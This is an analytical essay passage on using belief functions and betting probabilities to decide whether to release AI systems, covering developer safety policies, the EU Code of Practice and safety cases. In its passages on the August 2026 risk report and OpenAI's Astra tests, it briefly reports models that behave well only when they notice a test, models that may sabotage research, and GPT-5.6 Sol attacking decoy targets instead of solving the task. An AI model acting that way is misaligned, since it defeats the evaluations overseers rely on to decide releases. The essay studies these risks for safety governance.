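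Partial rules avoid such purchases because the agent can decline them, but they may also give no advice, as in the release example. Denœux and others defend this on the grounds that the information is too weak to rank the acts. The company still has to act, and Denœux and Shenoy say that an agent forced to choose between incomparable acts might choose arbitrarily. That is harmless with two urns but reckless when a catastrophe is possible. The company could adopt a default instead, but "hold unless release has a positive lower expected gain" gives the same decisions as a pessimism index of 1, and "release unless holding has a positive lower expected gain" the same as an index of 0. So a partial rule with a default is a complete rule, and the choice of default needs as much defence as the choice of an index. With the partial rule, the board can still see when the default decided the matter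 rather than the evidence.

Pessimistic rules can lead an agent to turn down good opportunities. In total ignorance, an agent with a pessimism index of 1 refuses a gamble that could lose 1 or win 1,000. With an index of 0.99, the agent values the gamble at 9.01 and accepts it. The objection therefore applies to the extreme case and is a reason to choose a lower index, but it doesn't determine how much lower.

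Cautious agents need not refuse free information, though people also worry that they will. The audit described earlier, which establishes whether the evaluation was sound, is worth 0.96 to an assessor with an index of 0.25 or more, who would otherwise hold the system back. This is the same value as under BetP. The audit is worth 0.36 to an assessor with an index of 0.1. It is worth nothing to an optimist with an index of 0, who would release the system even after learning that the evaluation was worthless.

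The audit is safe for every index because it settles what Jaffray and Wakker call an unambiguous event, one that no focal set straddles. Its probability is known, and the value of an act is the average of its values after each result. This averaging fails for ambiguous events, such as the jailer's answer in the three prisoners puzzle. Suppose an observer can have either 0.6 in cash or a ticket that pays 1 if prisoner a goes free. Before the jailer speaks, the ticket is worth 2/3, so the observer prefers it. After either answer, Dempster's conditioning lowers its value to 1/2, so the observer takes the cash. Someone who foresees this would pay up to 0.067 not to hear the jailer. This does not depend on the observer's attitude to ignorance, because the belief and plausibility that a goes free are equal before and after the answer. An agent who uses BetP would also pay.

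An observer who instead conditions each candidate probability separately finds that the chance of prisoner a going free lies between 1/2 and 1. A pessimist still takes the cash, but maximality and e-admissibility also allow the ticket, so an observer who uses either rule can keep the original choice after hearing the jailer. Denœux notes that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld compared the worst-case rule with e-admissibility and argued for e-admissibility when decisions are made in sequence.

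## What happens when an AI release decision rests on the betting probability?

One way to govern a dangerous activity is to set a tolerance limit, the highest probability of a stated harm at which the activity may go ahead. Suppose the company in the release example sets an illustrative limit of 1 per cent for catastrophe, which is close to the break-even probability of 1/101 that follows from valuing a safe release at 1 and a catastrophe at −100. The assessor still has a mass of 0.96 on "no catastrophe" and 0.04 on the whole frame, and must choose a number to compare with the limit.

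| Number compared with the limit | Value for catastrophe | Verdict at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0 | Release |
| BetP, ten outcomes (nine harmless) | 0.4 per cent | Release |
| BetP, two outcomes | 2 per cent | Hold |
| Plausibility | 4 per cent | Hold |

The limit lies between belief and plausibility, so the evidence does not settle whether the system meets it. Dividing the ignorance mass equally gives an answer, but that answer depends on which outcomes are listed. Listing three harmless outcomes beside one catastrophe brings the betting probability down to exactly 1 per cent. A board that hears "0.4 per cent" will think the system is well within the limit, although the company has no more evidence than when the figure was 2 per cent.

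Belief and plausibility do not depend on the list of outcomes, but belief is a bad rule for release decisions. Under total ignorance, catastrophe has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, so a company that went by belief would release any untested system, while one that went by plausibility would release none. The betting probability of catastrophe for an untested system is one half on a list of two outcomes, which is over the limit. On a list of 99 harmless outcomes and one catastrophe it is exactly 1 per cent, and the company could release a system about which it knows nothing.

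Because the plausibility rule treats the whole ignorance mass as danger, a company that follows it will hold back many systems that would have done no harm. If experience with similar systems suggests a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, combining that estimate with the evaluation gives 0.00004, as before, and belief, plausibility and BetP then agree. Relisting the outcomes also lowers BetP, but without any such evidence.

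### A limit of one in ten thousand

A company might think 1 per cent far too lenient for a catastrophe and choose 1 in 10,000. Let b be the mass on "catastrophe" and u the ignorance mass, on a list of n outcomes of which one is the catastrophe. Then

BetP(catastrophe) = b + u/n

and the system meets a limit L only if u is at most n × (L − b). When no evidence points to a catastrophe, b is 0, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 leaves very little room for ignorance.

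| Number compared with the limit | Largest ignorance mass that passes | Reliability the evaluation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.0001 | 99.99 per cent |
| BetP, two outcomes | 0.0002 | 99.98 per cent |
| BetP, ten outcomes | 0.001 | 99.9 per cent |
| BetP, a hundred outcomes | 0.01 | 99 per cent |

The release example, with its ignorance mass of 0.04, fails in every row. To make it pass by relisting the outcomes, someone would need to include 399 harmless ones, which a board would probably notice. On a short list, the betting probability and the plausibility differ only by a small factor, so both will usually fall on the same side of a strict limit. Dividing the ignorance mass equally among the outcomes therefore rarely lets a poorly tested system through.

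Few assessors could defend a reliability of 99.98 per cent for a single evaluation. Several independent evaluations can reach it together, because their ignorance masses multiply under Dempster's rule. Three findings of "no catastrophe", each 96 per cent reliable, leave 0.04³ = 0.000064, which passes even the plausibility rule. Twenty-four evaluations, each only 30 per cent reliable, leave about 0.00019, which meets the limit when there are two outcomes. A company can always run more weak evaluations, so long lists of passed tests ought to make a board suspicious.

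The multiplication assumes that the evaluations fail independently. Let c be the probability of a flaw that makes all of them worthless at once. The ignorance mass cannot fall below c, however many evaluations the company runs. To meet the strict limit with two outcomes, the assessor must show that the probability of a common flaw is at most 0.0002, and more tests of the same kind do not help show this.

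Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a verbal argument with the same structure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment (goals that their developers did not intend) that has gone unnoticed. It supports this with four claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, a study of Anthropic's actual training processes, and an assessment of the models' alignment. Each claim alone supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

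Such an argument can depend heavily on whether the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four lines is 80 per cent reliable. If they fail independently, the ignorance mass is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. With two possible outcomes, the betting probability of misalignment is half that, 0.0008. A 2 per cent chance of a flaw common to all four raises the ignorance mass to 0.0216 and the betting probability to 0.011, which exceeds even the lenient limit. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could make several of the four lines of evidence misleading at once.

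### What a failure hides

When a system fails a limit, the betting probability does not show why. Here are three sets of masses that all give catastrophe 2 per cent on two outcomes:

| | Mass on "catastrophe" | Ignorance mass | BetP(catastrophe) | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance only (release example) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Better evidence |
| Danger only (measured risk) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | A safer system |
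| Some of each | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Both |

In all three cases, the betting probability of 2 per cent is 200 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Better evidence might bring the release example under the limit, because nothing yet counts against the system. The measured risk won't fall unless the company changes the system or its safeguards. In the mixed case, a risk of 0.005 would remain even if every doubt were resolved in the system's favour, and that is still fifty times the limit. A company told only that its system failed at 2 per cent may spend months testing a system that needs redesign, or redesign one that needed only a proper test.

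### Hold and test

The masses allow a third verdict besides release and refusal. If the plausibility of catastrophe is within the limit, the company can release the system, because it passes even on the worst reading of the evidence. If the belief is over the limit, the system fails even on the best reading, and the company should hold it and change it. If the belief is within the limit but the plausibility is over it, the company should hold the system and test it further. The release example falls in this third case at both limits, however the outcomes are listed.

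The rule is only useful if some available test can shrink the ignorance mass. If none can, the company withholds the system permanently, as an assessor with a pessimism index of 1 would have done from the start. The company therefore needs to decide beforehand how long it will test and what it will do if the doubt remains, since the belief function determines neither.

An assessor who uses betting probabilities can also decide to test further, provided that they treat a test as one of the available acts. *A Belief-Function Based Decision Support System* (Xu, Hsia and Smets, 1993) describes a program that does this. It works out the best act on present evidence. Then, for each possible test, it works out the best act after a positive and after a negative result, weights the values of those two acts by the betting probabilities of the results, and subtracts the cost of the test. The program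 recommends the test with the highest value, or no test if that is better, and repeats the calculation for each possible result.

Their example is a radioactive leak near a river. The source is one of three underground dumps, one of four truck dumps, or a place that nobody knows about. Digging in the wrong place wastes money and delays the clean-up. With no evidence, equal division gives each of the eight possibilities a probability of 1/8, and the cheapest act is not to dig, at an expected cost of $150,000. Knowing the source for certain would cut the expected cost to about $39,000, and no test costs more than $7,000.

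Using experts' beliefs about how contamination would spread, the program recommends a first test at one point on the river. If the result is negative, it recommends a second test at one of the known sites. If the result is positive, it recommends no more tests and no digging at any known dump, because the leak must come from further up. How the outcomes are listed matters here too, because "a place that nobody knows about" counts as one possibility in eight, however many such places there are.

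In the release example, how the outcomes are listed can determine whether the company tests the system. With two outcomes listed, the audit described earlier is worth 0.96. With ten, release is already worth 0.60 without the audit, so the audit is worth only 0.36. If the audit costs 0.5, the company buys it when two outcomes are listed but releases the system unaudited when ten are. The three-way rule avoids this problem, though it doesn't account for the cost of testing or the losses from delay.

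### What developers do when they cannot rule a danger out

AI developers already hold releases, test and take precautions in this way, though without the arithmetic. OpenAI and Anthropic each define thresholds of dangerous capability and attach stronger safeguards to them. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as the company described it in 2025, Anthropic must apply the stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

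Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards, which aim to stop people from stealing the model or using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. It also reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

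OpenAI made similar choices about biological and chemical weapons. As a precaution, it classified ChatGPT agent as "High" capability. It said in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the ability that defines that level. OpenAI gave the same reason for classifying gpt-5-thinking as High.

GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, went through the whole sequence in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model meets that level if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level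 goal alone. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, continued testing, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model too.

By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system during tests and had turned them into working attacks. OpenAI now classified the model as Critical. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it judged "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra as the company's first model at that level.

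### How far this resembles a plausibility rule

"Cannot rule out" is close in meaning to high plausibility, because an event stays plausible until evidence supports its opposite. Suppose the frame has two outcomes, "below the threshold" and "at or above the threshold". Anthropic's policy calls for the stronger safeguards until the evidence sufficiently supports "below the threshold", so an assessor who has run no tests must apply them. A rule that required evidence of danger first would have left Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent with weaker protection.

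However, neither company assigns mass to a set of outcomes or computes a betting probability in these announcements, so these are not formal belief functions. A Bayesian who gives the Critical level a probability of 10 per cent could use the same words. OpenAI's August announcement also reflected evidence as well as ignorance, since Astra had already performed strongly in tests. In belief function terms, some mass was on "Critical" and much of the rest was on the whole frame. Tests over the following weeks moved the undecided mass towards "Critical".

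The companies must also have an unpublished cut-off for plausibility. No finite set of tests brings plausibility down to 0, so a company that took "cannot rule out" literally would have to classify every model at the highest level. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, as High rather than Critical, so it must have considered the remaining doubt small enough. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" doesn't specify a cut-off either. A plausibility rule with a number would require more consistency, because the company would have to apply the same cut-off to the next model.

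Deciding what a model can do also differs from deciding whether to release it. The companies use the plausibility-like rule to choose safeguards, where too much caution costs money and convenience. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A company can accept that much overhead to be cautious. Releasing Astra also required a judgement that the risk was low enough with the safeguards in place. For that judgement, OpenAI published test results but no probability of severe harm and no limit to compare it with.

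OpenAI's results for Astra contain both kinds of shortfall that a single probability would merge. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5 per cent it did not refuse is a measured weakness, and OpenAI relies on further layers of protection to catch such cases.

In another test, OpenAI put decoy targets around tasks that were very hard or impossible, to see whether a model would attack its surroundings instead of solving the problem. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. If such tests were independent and resembled real use, a developer would need about 30,000 of them with no attempts to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the tests do not resemble real use, a result of no attempts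 is not evidence of a low rate, and its weight belongs in the ignorance mass.

Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. But it acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which is roughly what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The August risk report continues the practice, although its headline claims are verbal likelihoods rather than numbers that a board could compare with a limit.

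A company can delay a model without having identified a particular danger. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to raise its safety and security standards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release. A company that decides in stages can change its mind after each one, so fewer of its decisions depend on a single number to represent everything it knows.

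### Safety margins in the European Code

The European Union's rules come closer to a tolerance limit. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and compare the risk with their own written, justified acceptance criteria. They may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withholding the model, and then assess the risks again, which amounts to holding and testing.

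Signatories must define most of these criteria in terms of what a model can do, in measurable tiers, and may add estimates of risk. They may express an estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. One of the Code's examples is a matrix that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. An assessor could report belief and plausibility as the ends of the percentage range, so the Code allows providers to use belief functions but does not require it. A single betting probability would also be acceptable, and the Code does not address how the list of outcomes affects that probability.

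The Code accounts for uncertainty through a safety margin. The margin has to allow for changes in the sources of risk (such as later gains in capability), limitations in the assessment, and the chance that safeguards fail. The Code's examples of limitations are evaluations that do not bring out everything a model can do and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. An assessor would need a record of that accuracy to justify a reliability of 96 per cent. A recital also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the available science cannot yet fully assess.

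How well a margin works depends on how the provider sets it. Suppose a company with a limit of 1 per cent requires a betting probability of at most 0.5 per cent. With ten outcomes, the release example has a betting probability of 0.4 per cent and still passes. A fixed fraction of the limit ignores how much the assessor doesn't know. If the margin is instead the gap between the betting probability and the plausibility, it is 2 percentage points with two outcomes and 3.6 with ten, so the betting probability plus the margin is 4 per cent in both cases. This margin also grows with the ignorance mass, as a margin for uncertainty should.

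CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose their own acceptable level of risk under the Code. They must fix it in advance, so they cannot loosen it when a release is near. But a provider that fixes a limit of 1 per cent and leaves the list of outcomes open can still move the betting probability across the limit by changing the list. To prevent this, it would have to fix the list as well, or compare plausibility with the limit instead.

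Amodei has proposed that regulators should be able to block a release if they find its risks unacceptable. A regulator with that power would also have to choose which number to use, and would probably find the provider's list of outcomes harder to check than its test results.

### Belief functions in safety cases

Researchers have formally applied evidence theory to safety cases, which railway engineers, among others, rely on. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case confidence propagation based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2019), by Rui Wang, Jérémie Guiochet and colleagues, describes a method that converts reviewers' judgements about each supporting claim into a belief, a disbelief and a remaining uncertainty. These are masses on "the claim holds", on "the claim fails" and on the whole frame. The method then combines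 them step by step up to the top claim, that the system is acceptably safe.

To reach a verdict, someone must again reduce the three masses for the top claim. Reviewers in this line of work tend to report both a decision and their confidence in it. One simple way to calculate these is to divide belief by the sum of belief and disbelief to get the decision score, and to use that sum as the confidence. In the release example, the decision score is 0.96/0.96 = 1 and the confidence is 0.96. The score of 1 alone would be as misleading as the conversions that give catastrophe a probability of zero. But a reader can recover the original masses from the score and the confidence together, which is impossible from a betting probability of 0.98.

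Safety cases are long, so they can fail a strict limit even when each claim is well supported. Suppose the top claim needs 20 independent claims to hold, each with a belief of 0.99 and no disbelief. The belief in the top claim is then 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, which leaves 0.18 on the whole frame and fails any limit mentioned so far. The result also depends on how finely the author divides the argument. If an author replaces one claim with five narrower ones and gives each a belief of 0.99 out of habit, the belief in that part falls from 0.99 to 0.95, although nobody has found a new reason for doubt.

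In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposals for putting numbers on confidence. They found that proponents usually supported a technique with an example in which it gave a plausible answer, and seldom with experiments or historical studies. Graydon and Holloway then constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible answers. They concluded that these techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

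The criticism applies fully to the release example. Checking whether evaluations with a reliability of 0.96 are sound 96 times in 100 would require a long record of evaluations and their outcomes, and no such record exists for catastrophes. A defender can answer that a verbal judgement of "very unlikely" lacks validation too, and that numbers at least let people see which assumption matters. This is a good reason to use the masses to find the weakest part of an argument. If one claim contributes most of the ignorance mass, it will probably still do so when every figure is somewhat wrong. A pass against a threshold of 1 in 10,000 is not robust in this way, because an error of 0.001 in the reliability of the evidence is enough to reverse it.
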